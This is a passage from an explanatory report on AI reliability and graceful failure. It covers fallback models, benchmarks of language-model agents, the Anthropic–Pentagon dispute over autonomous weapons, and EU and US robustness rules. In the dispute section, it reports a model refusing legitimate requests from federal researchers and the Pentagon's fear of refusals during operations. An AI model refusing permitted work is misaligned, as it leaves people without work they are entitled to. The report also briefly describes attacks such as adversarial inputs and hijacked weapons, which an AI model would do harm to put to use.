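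A second, simpler program checks the model's predictions for outliers using statistical process control, a factory method that estimates the normal range of a measurement and flags values outside it. If the predicted downtime for a generator has averaged 40 hours a year with a standard deviation of 4, the usual limits of three standard deviations are 28 and 52 hours. A prediction of 75 hours would prompt an engineer to check the generator, perhaps with a handheld vibration meter, before anyone takes it out of service.

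The last step is returning to a non-AI method. CISA and its partners specify only "traditional automation or manual" operation, which for maintenance would naturally mean the old schedule of overhauls. The company should decide beforehand what triggers the return, for example one missed breakdown in the first year, or outliers on three days in a week.

| What goes wrong | How staff find out | What the plant does |
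|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings stop arriving | The values are missing | Follows the schedule |
| The model makes a wild prediction | The outlier check flags it | An engineer inspects the generator |
| The model gets worse over months | Staff compare its predictions with actual faults | Returns to the schedule until the model passes new tests |
| The model calls a failing generator healthy | The model's output gives no sign | Relies on the next overhaul and the generator's automatic shutdown |

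In the last case, the outlier check doesn't help because "healthy" is the model's most ordinary prediction. Only equipment and routines that don't depend on the model protect the plant, so it should keep at least a reduced schedule of overhauls even while the model seems to work.

The fallback must also remain available for when the plant needs it. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, mentions a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Going back to a maintenance calendar is easier than running a whole plant by hand, but it still takes technicians and spare parts, and staff can lose skills they no longer practise.

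### Fallback models

Returning to the schedule whenever one sensor fails would waste the information from all the others. A plant could instead switch to a simpler fallback model trained to work without the missing data. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Trustly, a payments company that uses data from customers' banks to check millions of transactions a month for fraud. The system is designed for four kinds of failure: a bank's data are missing, the data are corrupted, the model is down, or the model responds too slowly.

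If a group of inputs is missing, Trustly uses a model trained without that group. If the main model doesn't respond in time, the software may try again. With 300 milliseconds for the whole decision and 100 for each attempt, it can try at most three times. For large payments, the software can run a fallback model in parallel so an answer is ready if the main model fails. If everything else is down, a small model built into the payment software makes the decision.

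Each step reduces accuracy somewhat. The worst of the ordinary fallback models scored about 9% below the main model on a measure of how well a model finds frauds without flagging honest payments, and the built-in fallback scored 58% below. Trustly can measure these losses in advance, which Polleti and colleagues consider a major advantage over hoping that one robust model will work whatever is missing.

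They report that fewer than one payment in ten million reaches the built-in model. At an assumed five million payments a month, that is fewer than one payment every two months. A complete outage lasting one minute would send more than 100 payments to the built-in model, as many as the reported rate allows in 19 years. The rate therefore suggests that a long outage of this kind has hardly ever happened, but it gives little information about how much fraud would get through during one.

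A company also can't prepare a model for every combination of missing inputs. Polleti and colleagues put the maximum number of fallback models for $N$ groups of inputs at $N!$, which gives the right answer for their example of three groups. But the number of ways to lose some of the groups and keep at least one is

$$2^N-2$$

This is 6 for three groups, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten. Polleti and colleagues sensibly suggest keeping only a few models that perform well.

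For a generator, the sequence might start with the full model, then move to one that works without vibration readings, and then to the maintenance schedule. The software can switch between them automatically because it can detect missing data, delays and outages. But it won't switch if the main model is wrong while the inputs look normal.

### The missing failure rate

The agencies' guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties. It sets no maximum failure rate for safety functions and does not give values for the thresholds at which operators should return to non-AI systems.

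The agencies can reasonably defend not setting a failure rate, because their advice covers everything from dams to factories and no single rate would suit them all. Industry standards also already set rates, including IEC 61508, which CISA and its partners cite when they define safety. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit at the strictest level of IEC 61508 as a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, although other summaries put it at one in 10,000.

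But the agencies concede that existing AI standards are mostly meant for office computing and that AI systems may not meet industrial safety certification. An operator may therefore know what rate to achieve but have no accepted way to show that a model achieves it. An operator under pressure to keep the system running can also set the thresholds at whatever level it currently reaches.

### How reliable language models are

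The agencies offer little evidence for their sentence on language models beyond the fact that these models can invent things. Researchers have since measured several aspects of the models' reliability, though not in industrial plants.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, meaning that they carried out tasks in several steps with software tools. One benchmark had 165 research and file-handling tasks, and the other had 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers ran every task five times and turned off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it. They scored consistency as

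$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t-1\right)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task $t$. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds five times out of five, and also if it fails every time, since the formula measures repeatability and not skill. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score only 0.04.

Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often did at least as well as larger ones. Over 24 months, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly. Many agents did worse on reworded instructions with the same meaning, which is worrying for a control room where each shift describes a fault in its own way. But most agents coped well when the researchers made software tools fail at random, and recent models broke far fewer rules.

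Abstention can make an unreliable adviser safer, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that engineers should count it as a success. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated. Their ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones had improved on the customer-service tasks, but not noticeably on the other benchmark, where some of the newest models had got worse. A plant, like an eye clinic, needs this second ability to decide which cases to send to a person.

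Abstention wouldn't catch every error either. Pan and colleagues imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. Every component appears to have worked, and there was no obvious reason for the model to abstain. Language models could therefore cause accidents in a plant even if they only give advice.

### Long tasks at low reliability

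The best-known evidence of rapid progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a given probability. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%.

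Those figures are impressive, but neither success rate is anywhere near enough for a safety function. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A rough value follows from METR's method, which assumes that the logarithm of a model's odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. The odds are 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%, so

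$$t_{99}\approx 16\text{ hours}\times\left(\frac{3}{16}\right)^{\ln 99/\ln 4}\approx 4\text{ minutes}$$

This extrapolation is shaky. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, giving a model a shorter task may not make it much more reliable.

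METR adds other caveats. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they are tidier than most real jobs. A horizon also doesn't show how failures are distributed. GPT-5, an earlier model, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its limit, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

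*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on work that a computer can check but were weaker on work that required judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Many safety decisions require judgement, since it may take months to learn whether an operator was right to keep a noisy pump running.

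Success rates on real work are also lower than the benchmark would lead one to expect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models, and at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs. Monitoring is probably the closest of these to watching over a plant, and the agents still failed at it about one time in five. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The comparison with the benchmark is loose because the tasks and models differ, and OpenAI's agents had doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks since March.

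The agencies' sentence is therefore convincing for any decision where no other safeguard would catch a mistake, but less convincing as a reason to keep language models out of safety work altogether. A model that reads maintenance logs and adds warnings to those the plant already has could prevent accidents, provided that it doesn't overwhelm staff with false alarms and they don't assume the plant is safe whenever it gives no warning.

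### What it costs to wait

Waiting does little harm where a simple shutdown device already works, or for the generator, which can stay on its maintenance schedule. It may do more harm in defending plants against hackers. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, warns that attackers are using AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster than traditional defences can respond, and calls for AI-enabled defences in industrial networks. A security executive quoted by SC Media describes water utilities where one person looks after everything from email to the controllers in the treatment plant. Such a utility could gain a lot from automated monitoring but, like a small rural hospital, is poorly equipped to test the product. The agencies' advice on language models doesn't rule out this kind of monitoring, because software that watches network traffic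 and alerts a person makes no safety decisions.

### What would justify revising the advice

Time horizons have been doubling about every four months. If the 99% horizon grows as fast, it would go from four minutes to three hours in just under two years. Models would still fail at one in a hundred tasks of that length, which is at least a hundred times the failure rate that the strictest industrial safety level allows, so longer horizons alone should not lead the agencies to change their advice.

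A measured failure rate on the decisions the model would make would be a better reason to rely on it. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a model makes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 decisions requires 30,000 test decisions with no dangerous errors. For one in 100,000, it requires 300,000. A language model could make that many decisions in a simulator, but it would be harder to invent enough realistic emergencies. The tests should repeat each case several times in different words and include cases that the model ought to pass to a person.

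The evidence would also have to be about the system in use. Pan and colleagues point out that it may no longer apply whenever someone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it uses. If a supplier replaces the model every three months, the plant needs to repeat the tests four times a year or have a contract that lets it keep the old version. An operator also cannot make up for a poor failure rate by having a second copy check the first, since Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

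The agencies could relax their advice in stages. Rabanser and colleagues propose that companies require minimum reliability scores before an agent moves from a trial into real use, with higher minimums for more autonomous agents. In a plant, a language model might begin by adding warnings, then suggest actions for an engineer to approve, and later adjust equipment within fixed limits. A separate shutdown device would stay in place throughout, so the model would not have to meet the strictest failure rate by itself. Replacing that device should come last, if at all, because it is cheap and simple and engineers already know how often it fails.

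## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, wrote a white paper advising militaries which uses of machine learning to avoid. The paper is undated but treats Google's decision to leave the US military's drone programme as recent, which places it in 2018. EFF's main rule was not to use machine learning in any application where an adversary can supply inputs, even indirectly, until researchers better understand attacks on these systems and can defend against them. That ruled out target selection, fire control, and most command, control and intelligence work. EFF recommended logistics, equipment diagnostics and repair, and defensive cybersecurity instead.

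The last recommendation fits badly with the rule, since hackers control much of a security program's input. It fits better with EFF's other concern, whether anyone can recover from a failure. Banks and internet companies usually recover when their automated systems trigger each other. EFF doubted that the same would be true of systems that select targets or respond automatically to incoming missiles.

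EFF's condition still isn't met, since even the best defences on RobustBench often fail under attack. The US military has still gone well beyond the limits EFF proposed. By early 2026 it was using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic did not object to these uses. Its dispute with the Pentagon that year was about a much smaller set of uses than EFF wanted to exclude.

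### What the Pentagon's own rules require

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it permits such weapons under several conditions.

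Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing, which is a form of abstention. The design must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive therefore calls for both robustness and graceful failure, as the nine agencies do for industrial plants, and like them it sets no maximum failure rate.

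Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each strike. A commander who decides where and when to release a weapon, knowing how it behaves, may have exercised enough judgment.

Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, so its promise to use a model only lawfully doesn't commit it to keeping these rules.

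### How the dispute unfolded

The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on facts that neither side contests. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which the two sides also disputed. The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

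In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be.

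Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

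Two days later Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. He said that he had offered to do joint research with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that it had not accepted. He also pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

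The Pentagon's stated position was close to Anthropic's. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But almost no weapon meets that description, since somebody has to launch it. If a soldier releases a drone over a town and the drone then picks its own targets, a human is involved, yet the drone is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and fully autonomous by Amodei's definition. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, also suggests that the dispute could be about how each side defines its terms.

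On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation about an hour later and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Michael wrote the four-page risk memorandum on 2 March. On 4 March, with the designation already signed, he emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached agreement.

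### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
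| Effect | Designation blocked | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no basis for fearing sabotage. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, neither side disputed that Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

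The appeals court read its law more broadly. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, and one judge dissented on this point. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers at a federal agency. The California court's order identifies the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved these refusals. Because the military version had different safeguards, the refusals are weak evidence of how it would behave.

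On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November the court had not decided, but Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed several similar rulings (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). There was no sign of a settlement. Michael called Anthropic a supply chain risk on television that day, according to a repost on a partisan site (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

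### Who should judge reliability

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Both sides argued that it is unreliable, but Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse a legitimate order. A refusal is normally the safer failure, as it was in eye screening, where a specialist could take over the case, but a unit under fire may have nobody who can take over.

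A model's supplier knows best how it was trained and where it tends to fail. Amodei wrote to Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Suppliers usually have a reason to exaggerate how well their products work, as Epic did with its first sepsis alarm, so a warning that costs the supplier money deserves some weight. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But Amodei's statement gives no failure rate and mixes the technical claim with moral ones, and an outsider can't tell from it what result would change his mind. Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it knows little about how its models perform in military use.

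The user knows the missions and the enemy, and answers to an elected government. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also evaluate each new Claude model before operational use, without Anthropic's supervision. A practical argument for the user is that a commander can't make plans that depend on a supplier's permission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. If that is right, the arrangement was unworkable for urgent operations, though the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

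However, a user in a hurry can misjudge its own tools. The department's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment before a supply chain designation, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating the contract. An official who wants to field a weapon has a similar conflict of interest when he certifies that it works. Allowing "any lawful use" doesn't solve this, because a lawful use can still be unreliable. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it sets no limit on how often a classifier may mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

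Some judges thought the technology's opacity was a reason to defer to the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That may justify declining to buy Claude, but it is a bad reason to trust a competitor's model with a weapon, because those models are black boxes too.

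Only a legislature can set a rule that binds every supplier and every future defence secretary, though it is badly placed to test a particular drone. Nolan reports that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts for all lawful purposes, so even if Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, other language models could still be used in them. Congress could require testers from outside the programme that is buying the weapon, set a maximum rate of wrongful attacks for each type, and demand notice of every waiver. The supplier would disclose known failures and stay free to refuse a sale, and the user would run the tests. This arrangement is slower than leaving everything to the Pentagon, but it would have let Anthropic and Michael discuss specific requirements instead of whether to trust each other.

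### Whether a weapon can fail gracefully

A missile strike on a bus cannot be undone, so an autonomous weapon has to fail gracefully before it fires, when it can still abort, refer the decision to an operator or return to base. After the strike, people can only keep the weapon from repeating the mistake.

Holding fire is often a good safe state for a drone hunting vehicles. It can be a terrible one for a ship. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark did not stop two Iraqi missiles, which killed 37 sailors. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they had taken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. If $p$ is the probability that an approaching object is a real threat, $H_m$ the harm from wrongly holding fire and $H_f$ the harm from wrongly firing, then firing does less expected harm only if

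$$p > \frac{H_f}{H_f+H_m}$$

The death tolls of those two incidents give a threshold of 290/327, or about 89%. The law of war doesn't allow commanders simply to trade civilian lives against soldiers' in this way, so the figure only illustrates the tradeoff between the two errors. A system that uses this rule needs a reliable estimate of $p$. Its own confidence score isn't one, because an enemy can raise it, as Lohn did with the photograph of Healy Hall.

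An enemy can also raise the share of strikes that are wrong without tampering with the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military. It recognises 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 1% of the others for military ones. It then attacks 19 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones, so about one strike in three is wrong. If the enemy withdraws 15 of its vehicles but the civilian traffic stays, the drone attacks about five military vehicles and the same 10 civilian ones. About two strikes in three are now wrong, though the drone recognises each type of vehicle as accurately as before. The sepsis alarm had the same problem, but here an opponent can control how rare the real targets are.

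An enemy can also attack the fallbacks. If the drone asks an operator whenever it is unsure, the enemy can jam the radio link, or confuse the drone so often that the operator can't keep up, much as the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's staff. EFF warned that people far from a weapon may take longer to notice that an enemy has taken control of it, and that whoever takes control of one weapon may be able to do the same to every other weapon running the same code.

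The remaining option is to limit the damage in advance, as the directive's rule on time and area does. A drone that carries one missile and must report back after firing it can make only one wrong strike before somebody reviews it. If 200 such drones share a flaw and take off together, they can make 200 wrong strikes, so the limit has to apply to the fleet. Designers can also restrict the targets. A weapon that fires only at objects approaching a warship at missile speed, in an area closed to civil aircraft, gives an enemy far fewer ways to make it kill bystanders.

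Tests can show that such limits work, but the 3/n rule holds only if the tests resemble actual combat. An opponent will try to create conditions that the tests didn't cover.

### The military case

The human crews of the Stark and the Vincennes both made mistakes under pressure. An autonomous weapon should be compared with a tired crew that has seconds to decide, and it may well do better. EFF's own notes list automated systems already in use, including guns that defend ships and devices that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles. If a person had to approve each shot during a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once, the ship could be left effectively undefended.

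Jamming strengthens the case for autonomous weapons, because a drone that can finish its mission alone still works after the enemy cuts its link to an operator. Amodei himself calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. If one army can deploy thousands of drones that need no link and its more cautious opponent can't, the opponent may lose soldiers and territory, and possibly the war. Its civilians might then suffer more from the defeat than they would have from the machines' mistakes.

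This is a serious argument for developing such weapons and testing them rigorously, but a weaker one for fielding them before testing is finished, because an unreliable weapon may not give the expected advantage. An opponent's rush to field its own weapons is also no evidence that they work. EFF raised the possibility that an enemy could trick or hack such systems into attacking their own side on a large scale, and that opposing systems could start or escalate a war by reacting to each other. It also recommended sharing safety research with rivals, arguing that Russian weapons that reacted unexpectedly would endanger Americans too.

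The disadvantage of waiting therefore depends on the weapon. It is large for missile defence, where targets are distinctive and people react too slowly, and the directive already exempts supervised systems of that kind from senior review. For a drone choosing among vehicles in a town, the army can keep an operator in control wherever the communications link works and accept that some missions will fail where it doesn't.

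Anthropic's refusal probably had little effect on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, because Parnell said the Pentagon did not want the kind at issue. The Pentagon lost more by giving up Claude for everything else. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September 2026 as the department's deadline for ending all its Anthropic-related activities, including the intelligence and planning work that neither side had called unreliable before the dispute.

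## European and US rules on robustness and safe failure

The European Union and the US government have both adopted rules on testing AI systems and planning for their failure. The EU's 2024 AI Act will cover companies and public bodies, but its robustness requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The US rules apply only to federal agencies, which have had to follow them since April 2026. Neither set of rules governs when to rely on autonomous weapons, because the Act excludes military systems and the US rules leave such weapons to the Pentagon's own directive.

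### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) go through it clause by clause in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Providers, usually the developers, must ensure that these systems achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which accuracy measures they used.

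The EU AI Act's robustness requirement covers only accidents. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, so a fragile model with a good fallback could comply. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also control feedback loops, in which the system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a film recommender can change what people like and then learn from their changed tastes.

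Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. Providers must take measures against adversarial examples, tampering with the training data or the model, and theft of confidential information.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as eye-screening software sold as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may serve a listed purpose in an area such as education, employment or law enforcement. Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ* explains that a provider who thinks a system in one of these areas is harmless enough to be exempt must document the reasons before selling it. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own safety rules.

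Providers must set up a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. An independent body normally takes part in the assessment of a medical device, but for most systems in the listed areas the provider carries out the assessment alone. National market surveillance authorities can investigate later, but in October 2026 member states were still setting them up, according to a lawyer quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). Epic's claims for its first sepsis alarm are a reason to be wary of self-assessment.

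### The complaint that the terms are vague

Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 is too vague for engineers to know what to build. It requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which sounds weaker than its other requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible". They reconcile the two by reading the stricter phrase as the definition of "appropriate" for robustness. But the Act also lets providers balance its requirements against each other, consider the state of the art and leave an "acceptable" residual risk. The best defence on RobustBench fails on four in ten ImageNet pictures. A provider could claim that this defence is appropriate because it is the state of the art, and a regulator could reply that the risk is still unacceptable.

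The wording is also slightly weaker for attacks, where a system need only be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues suggest the reason is that providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over attacks by others. The distinction is reasonable for assigning blame, but it gives less protection against attacks, where models are weakest.

Providers choose which accuracy measure to use. Epic's first sepsis alarm scored far better on overall accuracy than on the share of sepsis cases it caught, and a provider could truthfully report either. The choice also affects measured robustness, because researchers often define robustness by how much accuracy drops on altered or unfamiliar data.

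The Act does not define "consistent" performance either. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much a score varies over time, but a model that is equally bad every month would pass that test. On their reading, the Act also requires providers to assess each component of a system and combine the results, but does not specify how. Components that look acceptable separately can fail together, as the collision software and the map did in the Cruise crash.

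The usual reply is that the vagueness is deliberate. EU product law normally sets broad requirements and leaves the details to technical standards, which experts can revise more easily than a statute. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, the standard becomes "harmonised", and regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Nolte and colleagues accept this approach and address many of their recommendations to the people writing the standards. The approach makes sense for a law that covers both toys and medical devices, but it works only once the standards exist.

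### Where the standards stand

In late 2026 there was no harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness. In May 2023 the European Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. The two bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

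The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management, appeared that month. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following it creates a presumption of compliance with Article 17, which deals with how a provider organises its work. A provider could therefore have an approved process for checking its models but no agreed measure of whether a model is robust.

The drafts on accuracy and robustness seem to have returned to an earlier stage. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry from Serbia's standards body, lists a single draft on both subjects as Part 2 of a series, open for comment until January 2026. By July, Part 2 was about transparency, and neither subject appeared in the list of major European projects in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. On 4 August, DIN, Germany's standards body, opened separate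 projects on accuracy (*AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4) and robustness (Part 5). Work on attacks is further along, since CEN and CENELEC sent *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft on cybersecurity, to their national members for comment in May.

The German projects began 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. A European standard takes six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). These projects will probably be faster than average because the drafters can reuse the earlier text. They may also be able to skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well, under a shortcut that CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced for delayed AI standards. The drafters would then address comments from the consultation only in the next version, so the first edition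 could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

Outsiders also find it hard to see who is writing the standards. In May 2025 a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the AI committee and the minutes of one working group. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in November 2026 (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Openness matters because the experts may end up deciding what "appropriate" means, and some may work for companies that have to comply.

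The planned accuracy standard contains terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Even when finished, the standard is therefore unlikely to set a maximum error rate for sepsis alarms or benefit claims.

### The 2026 delay

In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

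Lawmakers explained the delay in the preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Both the standards and the national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without the delay, each provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant and perhaps redo the work once a standard appeared. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

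But testing a model doesn't require a European standard. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's alarm without one, and the Luxembourg data sheet lists a published international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The delay also has a lasting effect because, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act covers systems already in service on the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company can therefore launch a system in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties as long as it doesn't change the design significantly, which may discourage it from making improvements.

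The amendment also narrowed what the Act covers. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the amendment for removing machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly, and gives the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules. A "safety component" now means a component whose provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model sold purely to optimise a generator's performance could fall outside that definition, even if a wrong prediction could injure someone.

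Delaying the formal conformity assessment is easy to justify, because it depends on standards and authorities that do not exist yet. Delaying the duty to measure accuracy and publish the result is harder to justify, and lawmakers could have let that duty apply on time, at least for new systems.

### Failing safely beyond a system's knowledge limits

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 15 for private companies. The closest is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. Organisations that follow it should show before deployment that a system is safe and that the remaining risk is within their own tolerance. They should also show that the system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond its knowledge limits, meaning outside the conditions in which its developers have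 reason to trust its answers.

To meet this provision, a developer would have to write down the limits, give the system a way to detect cases outside them, and pass those cases to a fallback. Detecting them is the hard part, as it was for the cat-and-dog classifier shown a fish. Testers would then deliberately feed the system such cases to see what happens.

Under NIST's provision, a system should be both robust and able to fail gracefully, which is stricter than CSET's wording, where either is enough. However, each organisation chooses how much risk to tolerate. NIST's emphasis on knowledge limits also draws attention away from silent failures in familiar conditions, such as the cases Google's eye-screening system missed in India.

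### The memorandum on federal agencies

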